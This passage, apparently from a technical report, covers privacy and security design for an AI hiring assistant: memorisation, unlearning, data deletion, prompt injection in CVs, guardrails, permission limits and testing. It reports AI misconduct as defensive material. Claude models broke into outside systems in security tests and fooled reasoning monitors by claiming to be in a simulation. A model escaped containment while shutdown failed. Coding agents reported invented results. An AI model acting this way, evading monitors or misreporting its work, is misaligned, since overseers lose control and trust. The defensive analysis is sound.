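Reproducing a passage once doesn't prove that a model memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows ChatGPT repeating both a Star Trek quotation that was probably in its training data and original prose that was not. Researchers therefore have to show that a model is likely enough to produce the passage, and compare the passage with similar text from outside the training data. Earlier work summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that memorisation increases with model size and with repetition in the training data.

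*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how often models copy their training data when nobody is trying to extract it. The researchers used three models with public training data so they could check every output against it. When the prompts were ordinary sentences, at most 0.03% of outputs were copies of at least 50 tokens. When the prompts were the openings of training documents, the figure was 0.14% to 0.52%. With no prompt, or just one common word, the models often copied as much as they did from those openings, but most of that text was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data.

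This is fairly reassuring for someone whose CV appeared online once. But the study did not count personal details separately, and a low average doesn't guarantee that a particular person's details are safe.

Fine-tuning on personal records is much riskier. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They fine-tuned two models on 6,400 questions and answers about these people, and both models then reproduced every answer word for word. They wanted the models to memorise the records, so a model that a firm fine-tunes in the ordinary way might retain less.

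### Whether a model can forget

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. The aim is to avoid training it again from scratch. Many methods continue the training but maximise

error on the records to forget + λ × similarity to the old behaviour on other records

A larger λ better protects the model's other abilities. Hu and colleagues tested five methods of this general kind. After one of them, the model gave nonsense answers to questions about postcodes, and all the postcodes seemed to have been erased. With full access to the model, the researchers still recovered up to 97% of them.

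Another method taught the model to give refusals such as "I don't know". The model's error on years of birth was 0.82, where 0 means every answer is right, but it fell to 0.03 when the researchers examined the model directly. The method had changed the model's answers without removing the information. The same examination recovered nothing beyond chance from a comparison model fine-tuned without the records in question.

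The postcode test covered only five people and two small models. An outsider using a hosted model also lacks the researchers' access. However, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model can pass standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. The research summarised in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) consistently found such leaks.

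Routine compression can also undo unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites work in which storing the weights less precisely restored up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little of the personal data in their study, so results for general knowledge may not apply to personal details.

For now, a deployer should assume that it cannot delete personal data from a foundation model's weights. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, acknowledges in its draft guidelines on web scraping (2026) that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. If sensitive details such as health data get into a model by accident, the EDPB expects companies to filter the outputs. It mentions unlearning as an alternative if the technique can ever guarantee deletion.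 Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that the EDPB does not always adjust its requirements to account for the difficulty of deletion.

### Keeping applications outside the weights

The firm can avoid most of the problem by keeping applications in a retrieval store and sending the model only the passages needed for each request. Every passage is labelled with a candidate number, a vacancy and an expiry date. To remove a candidate, the firm deletes everything with that number, including the search index entries, without changing the model's weights.

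Before any text leaves the firm, a redaction program replaces names, addresses and telephone numbers with placeholders such as "Candidate 4471". This limits what the provider receives, and it also supports the fairness measures. The firm keeps the table that links placeholders to names, and ordinary code puts the right name into the finished letter.

A redacted CV is usually still personal data. One test in the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) is whether a record contains a unique combination of details. A list of three employers with exact dates will often be unique.

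The CV remains personal data while the provider processes it for the firm, even though the provider can't recognise the candidate, because the firm can link Candidate 4471 to a name. Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026) explain in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* that the EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. But under the draft guidelines, a company that processes data on a client's behalf must treat it as personal if it is personal for the client.

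If the firm needs to fine-tune a model, it should use invented applications. If it uses real ones, it should keep the original weights and a list of the records it used. To remove one person's data, it can then discard the tuned version and fine-tune the original again without that person's records, much as it would retrain Version A.

The firm also needs expiry dates for copies that the system makes as it runs. A cache stores answers for reuse, and conversation memory keeps the assistant's notes between sessions. The firm might clear the cache every night, delete prompts after 30 days, and erase conversation memory when a vacancy closes. For traces, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) suggests separate retention rules for routine data and for evidence that a regulator may need.

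### One candidate's deletion request

Suppose the firm rejects a bookkeeper in March, and in September the bookkeeper asks it to delete all their data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can demand deletion on several grounds, including that the firm no longer needs the data. The firm can keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. If the bookkeeper could still sue for discrimination, the firm may keep the evidence it needs, but it should restrict access and record why it kept the evidence. It then works through every place that holds the bookkeeper's data.

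| Where the data is | What the firm does | Can the firm delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant database | Deletes the CV, the form with extracted facts and the scores | Yes |
| Retrieval store and search index | Deletes all passages with the candidate number, then searches for the name as a check | Yes |
| Placeholder table | Deletes the link between the number and the name | Yes |
| Cache and conversation memory | Deletes entries with the number and checks free-text notes by hand | Mostly |
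| Recruiters' inboxes and downloads | Tells staff what to delete and searches shared folders | Mostly |
| Traces | Deletes personal content unless a legal duty or claim requires it | Yes |
| Backups | Lets them expire, and repeats the deletion if it restores one | Yes, after a delay |
| CV parser company and model provider's logs | Instructs both companies to delete the data and asks for confirmation | Only through the contract |
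| Job board's own copy | Tells the candidate whom to contact | No |
| Provider's model weights | Blocks known details in outputs and forwards the request | No |

Conversation memory is easy to overlook. A note such as "the applicant from the bakery wanted too much money" contains neither a name nor a candidate number, so an automatic search will miss it. The firm also has to keep a short list of deleted candidate numbers so that it can repeat the deletions after restoring a backup.

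In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle requests to erase personal data, and 764 organisations answered their questions. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that half of the authorities that responded had concerns about backups. Some organisations also claimed to anonymise data when they had only masked part of it. The EDPB recommends a "data deletion matrix", which lists each type of data with its legal basis and retention period. The report also mentions that the Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests and having no procedure for them.

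The last row of the table is the hardest to explain to the candidate. The firm can truthfully say it never used the CV to train a model, but it can't promise that the provider's model contains nothing about the candidate, because the provider may have copied a public profile years before the application.

### What separation costs

Redaction programs make mistakes, which the firm can measure by marking the identifying details in 200 CVs by hand and counting how many the program misses. Suppose each CV has ten such details and the program finds 98% of them. If the misses are independent, 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of CVs are fully redacted, and about 370 of the month's 2,000 applications reach the provider with at least one detail visible. But the misses may be concentrated among people whose names the program doesn't recognise as names, so the firm should compare error rates between groups.

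A program can also remove too much. If it treats "Marie Curie fellowship" as a person's name, the candidate loses credit for an award. Even correct placeholders can disrupt the model. In the name-removal test by Hoffstedde and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o frequently refused the task.

Retrieval can show documents to the wrong person. Suppose an employee applies for a job in another department. If the search covers every application and the model has to decide what to withhold, the employee's current manager could ask who wants to leave and get a correct answer. The document store should apply the manager's access rights before it searches, so that the application never reaches the model. Cached answers need the same access checks, because otherwise a manager who repeats a question from HR could receive the answer prepared for HR.

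Separating and redacting personal data can also make answers worse. If retrieval returns three passages and a candidate's qualification is in a fourth, the model's output will list it as missing. Removing employers' names makes a CV harder to identify, but also hides whether the candidate did bookkeeping for a bakery or a bank. The firm can test the effect of redaction by ranking the same CVs with and without it and asking recruiters to judge the differences.

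### Searching several stores without pooling them

Some organisations cannot put all their documents in one store. In federated retrieval, each organisation or branch keeps its own store. A coordinator sends the question to every store, and each applies its own access rules and returns a few passages. The coordinator then combines the passages for the model. If the firm's branches in five countries worked this way, each could delete a candidate's data from its own store without having to change a central copy.

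The coordinator has to wait for the slowest store. If each of the five stores answers within a second 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five answer within a second only 77% of the time. Relevance scores from different stores may not be comparable, so a weak passage from one store can displace a strong one from another. The model's input still combines the retrieved passages, and the cache and trace may too, so those copies need the usual deletion rules.

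This complexity is worthwhile when separate owners, such as several hospitals, are allowed to answer questions from their records but cannot legally pool them. A single firm with 2,000 applications a month is usually better off with one data store and strict access rights.

### Does the model itself contain personal data?

In 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) to rule on whether a model trained on personal data can be anonymous, because the national authorities had no common position. The argument for anonymity is that a model's weights contain statistical relationships rather than records that someone can pick out and read. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that models usually don't contain separate records, but states that the weights may still have "absorbed" personal data, which people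 can sometimes extract.

A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if, for everyone in its training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the person's data from the model or that the data would appear in answers to queries, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, and may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can access.

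The 2026 draft on anonymisation makes the test more precise: whether a conclusion about a person depends on that person's own record. Someone could guess from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the statement isn't Connor's personal data because the guess doesn't depend on his record. If nobody can trace how a system reached a conclusion, the EDPB suggests comparing the results with and without the person's record. Hu and colleagues made a very similar comparison, and most of their supposedly cleaned models still revealed the records. Doing this for a large commercial model would require retraining it, so authorities will probably have to rely on weaker evidence, such as attempts to extract data.

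The memorisation research supports judging each model separately. Models retain some personal records, but a given model doesn't necessarily retain data about every person in its training set.

Whether a model contains personal data matters to deployers as well as providers. If it does, the Opinion expects a deployer to make an appropriate check that the provider did not develop the model unlawfully. The deployer should look at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. The check should be more detailed if the deployer's own use is riskier. Using a model for hiring calls for a careful check, but most providers publish little about their training data.

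The law may also change. According to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), the European Commission has proposed that information should count as personal data only for a holder that can reasonably identify the person. Another proposed article would let companies rely on "legitimate interest" to train models on personal data. Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that member states opposed that article, although the EDPB had supported it with safeguards. By mid-2026, negotiators had still not reached political agreement on the GDPR changes, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026).

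Under the narrower definition, a firm that uses a hosted model could argue more strongly that the model's weights are not personal data for that firm. The applications in its retrieval store would still be personal data, because the firm knows who sent them.

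## Checking outputs and limiting what the system may do

Strangers write the applications in the firm's retrieval store, and Version B's model reads them alongside the firm's own instructions. An applicant could add a line in white type telling the model to rank their CV first. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for cases where a model treats text in a document, email or web page as an instruction.

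Version A's model had no instructions to override, and the team could test its scores before release, so checking each score at runtime would have added little. Version B writes free text and takes actions. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, points out that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute and that the effects are often permanent. The firm therefore has to check the system's inputs, outputs and attempted actions while it runs. It also has to make some actions impossible, regardless of what the model outputs.

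### Where the checks sit

The reference architecture by Lu and colleagues already has guardrails for the user's request, the retrieved text, the intermediate steps and the final output. In Version B, these guardrails could strip white-on-white text from CVs, or stop a plan that includes a web search for applicants' names. Version B also needs checks on its tool calls. For example, before the system sends an email, ordinary code can compare the recipient's address with the one in the application.

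A check at one of these places can't replace checks at the others. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, attacked an AI research assistant made by NVIDIA that summarises documents, revises the summary and then finalises it. They wrote 22 attack scenarios, prepared 21 attacks for each and ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They scored the risk in the output from 0 to 1 after each of the three steps.

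When the attack came from a retrieved document, the average score fell from 0.38 after the first step to 0.17 after the last. When the user made the harmful request directly, it rose from 0.42 to 0.44. The revisions gave some protection against attacks in retrieved documents but none against harmful requests from users, so Version B needs its check on managers' questions at the start.

A system needs to check the model's tool calls as well as its text. *Mind the GAP*, a study Koch cites, found that a model's safety in text does not reliably carry over to its tool calls. An assistant might write that it cannot share an applicant's address and, in the same step, call the tool that sends it.

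Nowaczyk places an "execution gateway" between the model and its tools. The gateway accepts a call only if it fits a fixed format and meets set conditions, and where possible it simulates the action first. In Version B, the email tool could require a candidate number, a template and an approval number. The gateway would then reject any call without an approval number, however persuasive the letter is.

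### Rules, small classifiers and a second model

A check can be a rule in ordinary code, a small classifier trained to recognise one kind of problem, or a second foundation model. Published comparisons of all three on the same requests are hard to find, so the table gives general tendencies.

| Check | Cost and speed | Usual errors | Example in Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Almost free, well under a second | Misses whatever its author did not foresee | Does the address match the application? |
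| Small classifier | Cheap, usually a fraction of a second | Misses unfamiliar wording and flags innocent text that resembles the problem | Does this passage contain health details? |
| Second foundation model | Another model call, often several seconds | Misjudges some cases, varies between runs, and can itself follow planted instructions | Does the file support this claim? |

Only the second model can handle a question like the last one, but it is an imperfect judge. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score many of their attacks as 0, 0.5 or 1, then compared 99 of its scores with human labels. The two agreed exactly in 76.8% of cases and were within half a point in 98%. GPT-4.1 gave a lower risk score than the human in 14.1% of cases and a higher one in 9.1%. It also had instructions written for each scenario, so a vague request to "check this letter for problems" would probably produce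 worse results.

Checking everything with large models is expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system that monitors models in stages as they reason. Classifiers flag suspicious activity for an automated investigator, which can alert staff. A small firm can also check in stages, using rules first, then a classifier, and a second model only for cases that need judgement.

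### How many alarms are right

Even a good check can raise mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful, and a check catches 95% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The check would flag 95 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
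| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or 32%, are correct. Catching every harmful request would raise this share only to 34%, or 100 of 298. Wrongly flagging 0.2% of harmless requests instead of 2% would raise it to 83%. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 5% of the original check's alarms would be correct.

So a buyer cannot use a vendor's claim of a 95% catch rate to work out how many alarms will be false. The numbers also affect what should happen after an alarm. Blocking every flagged request would turn away 198 people with legitimate business, while having a person spend two minutes reviewing each alarm would take just under ten hours.

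### When two checks miss the same things

Adding a second check seems like an easy way to catch more. If each misses 10% of harmful requests, both might be expected to miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful requests together miss 1% only if their errors are independent. If the second check misses 60% of what got past the first, the pair misses 6%. Adding a second check also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, independently of the other, together they flag almost 4%. For 9,900 harmless requests, that means 392 false alarms instead of 198.

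Checks built on language models are likely to miss the same problems, since such models often share errors. A check can also repeat the mistakes of the system it watches. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Afterwards the company tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed one of the three incidents it studied in depth, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. Separate classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked all three.

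Checks that use different information are better suited to Version B. A second model that reads the assistant's explanation of a ranking may miss a misreading of the CV that the explanation repeats. A program that compares the extracted facts with the original file is more likely to catch it.

### What guardrails have achieved in tests

Ghosh and colleagues also tested a simple guardrail. In four scenarios where planted text made the agent insert unrelated links or phrases into its report, they added an instruction against this to the prompt for the last step. The average risk score fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in each scenario. The researchers did not measure whether the instruction made ordinary reports worse.

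Checks can also help or hinder a system's ordinary work. Koch cites *ToolSafe*, in which checking each step reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average and raised the completion of legitimate tasks by roughly 10%. Completion can rise because an agent that ignores a planted instruction can continue with its assigned task.

A stricter design called CaMeL works out the sequence of steps from the user's request alone, so text in a document can supply values but cannot add a step. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, reports that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In Version B, such a design would stop a CV from making the assistant email the shortlist to a stranger. The CV could still influence its own score, because scoring the CV is one of the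 permitted steps.

General-purpose models are weak safeguards without special preparation. In *WebGuard*, another study that Koch cites, leading models recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. Newer models may do better, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of getting past a filter and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 87%. Real attackers also learn from their failures. Filters are useful against accidents and casual misuse, but the firm should assume that a determined attacker will defeat many of them.

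### Limits that do not depend on the model

The main protection against an attack that gets through is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires. If Version B's email tool can send messages only to addresses in the current vacancy's applications, a hidden sentence cannot make it send messages to anyone else.

Many agents have far more access than this. Errico describes calendar connections with administrator rights over a company's whole workspace, and tools for reading a database that can also write to it. Koch argues that filtering alone usually can't make such an agent safe. The filter would have to recognise every harmful use of every tool, whereas removing a tool prevents all its uses.

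The limit also has to be enforced outside the prompt. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the network had been isolated as intended. A developer could easily make the same mistake with Version B by writing "you can only email applicants" in the system prompt but connecting an email tool that accepts any address.

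### Authority along a chain of delegation

Permissions become harder to track when one agent passes work to another. Suppose a hiring manager may read applications and comment on them but may not reject anyone. The manager asks Version B to reject the weakest applicants, and Version B hands the task to a letter-writing agent that is allowed to send email. If the email tool checks only the letter-writing agent's permissions, the rejections go out. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

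Tallam's remedy is to calculate what every link in the chain is allowed to do:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

K₀ is the set of permissions of the person who made the request, each later K belongs to an agent further along, and ∩ means "only what both sets contain". Here the sets could be:

- Manager: read applications, comment
- Version B: read applications, rank, send letters
- Letter-writing agent: read applications, send letters

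Reading applications is the only permission in all three sets, so the system does not send the letters. If a recruiter who may send letters makes the same request, K* contains both reading and sending, but the approval gate on rejections still applies. Adding another agent to the chain cannot expand K*.

Every permission also has an expiry time, which an agent cannot extend when it passes the permission on. Short time limits matter because the design records what people were allowed to do when they delegated the task. If the firm dismisses a recruiter at noon, an agent working for that recruiter could keep its permissions until they expire, unless someone revokes them.

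The formula can't detect a harmful combination of permitted actions. A recruiter may be allowed to open a medical letter and to email an outside agency, but an assistant that does one after the other may have leaked health data. The system needs a record of what the agent has already done, as with the split purchase orders. It may also need the user's original request. Errico's example is deleting database records, which a system should normally block but allow when the user has asked it to clean up test data.

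### The five-plane architecture

Tallam's design, published in June 2026, combines these ideas in five planes, or layers of control. The reasoning plane decides whether an action may go ahead, and the network, identity, endpoint (the machine that runs the software) and data planes carry out the decision. Companies already have controls of these last four kinds, but each usually makes its own decision with only part of the information.

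Suppose Version B is about to send an approved rejection to Candidate 4471. The reasoning plane examines the plan, the chain of permissions and the earlier actions in the session, then instructs the other planes. The data plane releases only that candidate's file, and the identity plane issues a short-lived credential with only the permissions this action needs. The network plane allows a connection only to the mail server, and the endpoint plane confirms that the software is running on an approved machine. If any plane whose approval the action requires cannot complete its step, the letter is not sent.

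The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points: when the agent makes a plan, retrieves text, chooses a tool, fills in the tool's inputs, acts, receives the result, and completes the record. At each point, it has six options besides a plain yes or no.

| Response | What it does | Example in Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Holds the agent until a condition is met | Hold an invitation while the system rechecks the recruiter's permissions |
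| Escalate | Passes the decision to a person or a higher authority | Ask a recruiter to approve a rejection |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Block outside email after the agent opens a medical letter |
| Modify | Rewrites the proposed action | Replace a name with a candidate number |
| Defer | Waits for a particular event, up to a deadline | Hold a job offer until the references arrive |
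| Rollback | Returns to an earlier state and reverses what it can | Cancel a wrongly booked interview |

Pausing and deferring are similar. The main difference is that a deferral goes back for a new decision when it reaches its deadline. Tallam treats a plain refusal as a pause that never ends.

Graded responses can save useful work. If a yes-or-no system finds a name in a request to the provider, it has to block the request or let the name through, whereas a graded system can modify the request to remove the name and still complete the task. Rollback is the hardest response to provide because some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed. Tallam therefore requires explicit authorisation before any such action. The firm could also hold approved letters in an outbox for an hour to give recruiters time to cancel a mistake.

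Approval rules should cover an effect rather than a particular tool. In one of Tallam's examples, an agent gets round a rule about external email by putting the information in a meeting invitation. Version B might mark an application as closed in the applicant portal, which then sends its own rejection notice. An approval gate on the email tool would not stop that notice, so the firm should require approval for any action that ends an application.

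### What Tallam measured and what Tallam argued

Tallam wrote a reference implementation of the part that makes decisions. It simulates the agent and the four enforcement planes instead of connecting to real ones.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| No agent has more authority than its whole chain allows | Measured: correct for 5,000 random chains, and the program rejected all 5,000 attempts to add a permission |
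| Decisions are fast | Measured: 5 to 15 microseconds on average with 32 policy clauses |
| An incomplete set of records still puts a limit on what the agent could have done | Measured: held in 1,000 invented workflows |
| Someone can detect a deleted record | Measured: 88.2% of deletions with a hash chain alone, 100% with regular confirmation of its latest entry |
| The design stops seven kinds of threat | Argued through worked examples, a few of which Tallam replayed in code |
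| Five planes are necessary and sufficient | Argued |
| Better control makes agents more useful overall | Argued, on the grounds that companies will deploy agents they can control |

The measurements show that the program follows its own definitions with a delay too short for users to notice, but they don't measure how often an attack on a real agent would succeed or how many legitimate actions the system would block. The times also exclude the enforcement planes, where a detailed check on data can take seconds. Tallam calls the lack of a full test the most important open problem in the paper.

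Two practical obstacles may matter more to a firm that wants to build the design today. Few agent programs let outside software inspect a plan before the agent starts on it, and many allow checks only at the tool call, one of the seven points. No existing policy language can express everything the reasoning plane needs. A firm can still adopt the intersection rule and the graded responses at its tool calls, which would cover Version B's letters and bookings.

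### Governing actions and training the model

Tallam's architecture governs what an agent does and leaves the model's behaviour to others. It does not try to detect a sentence hidden in a CV, but if that sentence leads the assistant to request something beyond its delegated authority, the request fails. This suits a deployer using a hosted model, because the limits do not require access to the model's weights and stay in place when the provider updates it.

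Limiting an agent's authority does not prevent it from doing harm within that authority. If Version B ranks women lower than equally qualified men, it does so with the same permissions it needs for any ranking. A letter that credits a candidate with the wrong degree can still go to the right address with a valid approval. Tallam accepts that the architecture cannot improve poor judgement and that work on the model itself remains essential.

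Anthropic's incidents support the case for that work, because the outer limit had failed and only the model's own conduct was left to prevent harm. In a simulated version of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company found some evidence that changes in training explain part of the improvement, but it is cautious about how far the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

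A fall from 80% to 30% is worthwhile, but 30% is still far too high to justify leaving the network connection open. The firm cannot train its provider's model, but it can compare how models behave when a permission is missing or an instruction is ambiguous. It should then set Version B's permissions on the assumption that the model might choose badly.

### What human approval costs

Asking a person to approve every action takes a lot of time, even if it sounds like the safest option. Suppose Version B takes three actions for each of the month's 2,000 applicants: it sends an acknowledgement, updates the file, and sends a decision or an invitation. At 30 seconds each, approving all 6,000 actions would take one recruiter 50 hours, which is more than a full working week.

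Thirty seconds is also too short to compare a letter with a CV. If 1% of the actions are wrong, the recruiter finds a real problem only about once every 50 minutes and approves everything else, so they are unlikely to stay alert.

There is less direct evidence on this than the literature suggests. Errico writes that overloaded reviewers start approving requests automatically, but cites other work for this and did not measure it. Tallam warns that reviewers rubber-stamp requests that have too little context, and leaves the design of a good approval screen as an open problem. Errico is discussing software agents that make hundreds of calls a minute, so recruiters with a slower queue may do better. The firm can test this by occasionally adding a letter with a known error to the queue and recording how often recruiters catch the error.

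It can also require approval only for rejections. If 1,500 of the 6,000 actions are rejections, a recruiter can spend two minutes on each in the same 50 hours. Acknowledgements can go out after an automatic check, and the assistant can correct mistakes in files later.

The approval screen also needs protection. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval requests or showed the user one action while the system carried out another. In Version B, ordinary code should therefore build the screen from the exact letter and address that the email tool will use. If the model writes a summary for the recruiter instead, a planted instruction could change the summary too.

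### A stop control that works

Some failures become visible only after the system has started to act, so staff need a way to stop it. Nowaczyk calls for a "safe halt", in which the agent stops acting and the system gives a short explanation and passes the case to a person.

A stop control can fail when people need it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a research model within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

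OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement, the safeguards include a mechanism that stops the model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that makes 300 tool calls a minute could make 175 more calls in that time, or 45,000 if stopping it took two and a half hours.

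Version B's stop control should work even if the assistant ignores a message telling it to stop. The firm can cancel the assistant's credentials at the email and calendar tools without the provider's help. It also has to clear the outbox, or letters already waiting there will still go out after the assistant has stopped. Recruiters then need a list of unfinished cases, so that a candidate whose interview was half booked hears from a person.

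## Testing whether the architecture does what it promises

The firm cannot know that its stop control, or any other component, works until someone has tried it on the complete system. Version A needed much less testing. Its team could set aside 1,000 past applications with known outcomes, run the model on them once and compare the scores with those outcomes. The same CV always got the same score, so the result held until the next retraining.

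### What a model test leaves out

Version B's letters have no answer key. Its answers also vary between runs, so exact-match tests are unreliable, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out. The provider's own test scores aren't enough either, because the provider tested none of the firm's retrieval, prompt templates or reasoning components. According to *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025), all of these influence the output.

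Even the file format of a document can change an AI system's decision. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put the same content into four formats, including plain text and CSV, a simple table format. They uploaded the files to four AI document services, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Over 48,000 runs, the decision differed between formats in 41% of cases on average. In one medical example, GPT-4o gave two patients equal priority when their records were in a text file. When the same records were in a CSV file, it put one patient first because of details about their jobs.

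Some of that variation may be chance, because repeated runs were often inconsistent too. In about a quarter of cases, the evidence behind the decision also changed with the format. In over a third of those cases, the decision stayed the same, so a test that compared only decisions would have missed the change.

The name-swap test is an example of metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes something that should not matter and checks that the result stays the same. The method suits the firm because testers don't need to know the correct result in advance. Staff can also test the system by saving a CV as a PDF instead of a Word file, or by listing the same applicants in a different order.

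### Reviewing the design by scenario

The firm can find some gaps before it runs any tests. A recruiter and an engineer go through the design one possible failure at a time. They ask who the failure would affect, which component should catch it and what record would remain.

| What fails | Who is affected | What should catch it | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parser returns an empty second page | Applicants who send scanned CVs | A rule that compares the amount of text with the number of pages | Original file, extracted text, warning |
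| A recruiter approves one letter and the system sends a later draft | The rejected applicant | The approval gate, which compares the two texts | Approved text and sent text |
| The provider's filter refuses an application that mentions domestic violence | The applicant | A rule that passes every refusal to a recruiter | Refusal message and request number |
| The ranking puts older applicants lower | Applicants over 45 | Nothing at present | None, because the application form does not ask for age |

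The last row justifies the meeting, because the firm planned a monthly audit for gender and nobody noticed that it could not run the same audit for age. The plaintiffs' expert in the Workday case had the same problem. The firm can fix this by asking applicants for their age group on a voluntary form that is kept out of the model's input.

### Single controls, whole runs and deliberate faults

Each control needs its own test of both what it should stop and what it should let through. To test the approval gate, staff might submit 150 letters with a valid approval and 150 with a missing, expired or mismatched one. The gate should send all of the first group and none of the second.

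Tests need to show that a control works, not just that it exists. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) had two AI agents write programs that detect skin cancer in photographs. They used four instructions, ranging from one that did not mention fairness to one that suggested specific ways to treat light and dark skin equally, and ran each seven times per agent. Under the most detailed instruction, all seven programs from one agent measured fairness and tried to correct for it. A reviewer who checked only for those steps would have passed all seven, yet the programs were no fairer on an independent set of images, and their results for the darkest skin were often close to guessing.

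In some runs, none of the agent's programs worked, but it still reported invented performance figures. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The firm should still calculate test results from its own logs and never from a summary the system wrote.

Controls that pass their own tests can also fail when combined. Suppose the redaction program replaces email addresses with placeholders, and the address check then compares the placeholder with the address in the application. The two never match, so every letter is blocked even though both controls work as designed. To find such faults, the firm has to run realistic cases through the whole system, from the uploaded file to the outbox. It could assemble 300 cases, some invented and some from old applications that it is still allowed to keep, including scanned pages, foreign certificates and hidden instructions. According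 to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI does something similar before its staff use a new model in their daily work, replaying records of past sessions with its programming tool to see how the new model tends to behave.

In fault injection, testers deliberately break something in a copy of the system that cannot reach real candidates. They might cut the parser's output in half or make the provider's service time out, then check whether Version B stops safely or carries on with half a CV. OpenAI planned for one such fault in the central stop control for its research jobs. If the control becomes unavailable, the models stop producing output.

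Staff can also measure what a check contributes by switching it off. Suppose they plant 40 false qualifications in draft letters. If 4 reach the recruiter's approval screen with every check on, and 22 reach it with the verifier off, the verifier stops 18 errors that no other check catches. If the number had stayed at 4, the firm would be paying for a component that adds only delay.

### How many applicants a test needs

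Planted errors need few cases because the tester knows what should happen. Comparing real groups of applicants takes many more. Suppose Version B selects 30% of men, and the firm wants to notice if it selects only 25% of women. The ratio is 0.83, so the four-fifths rule would not flag it. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a fair system raises a false alarm in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real gap of this size four times out of five. With these rates,

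n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

If half of the firm's 2,000 monthly applicants are women, the firm needs five to six weeks to collect data on 1,250 people in each group. After one month, the test would have only a 71% chance of detecting the gap. Detecting a gap of 2.5 points would require about 5,100 people per group, or five months of applicants.

Gaps are harder to detect when one group is small. If a minority makes up 10% of applicants, the firm needs about 6,600 applications in total to detect the same five-point gap, which take more than three months to collect. For a single vacancy with 30 men and 30 women, the test would reliably detect only a fall from 30% to about 5%, so the firm has to pool similar vacancies.

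Running the same CVs repeatedly does not make up for a shortage of people. If staff run n CVs m times each, the results are worth about as much as

n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

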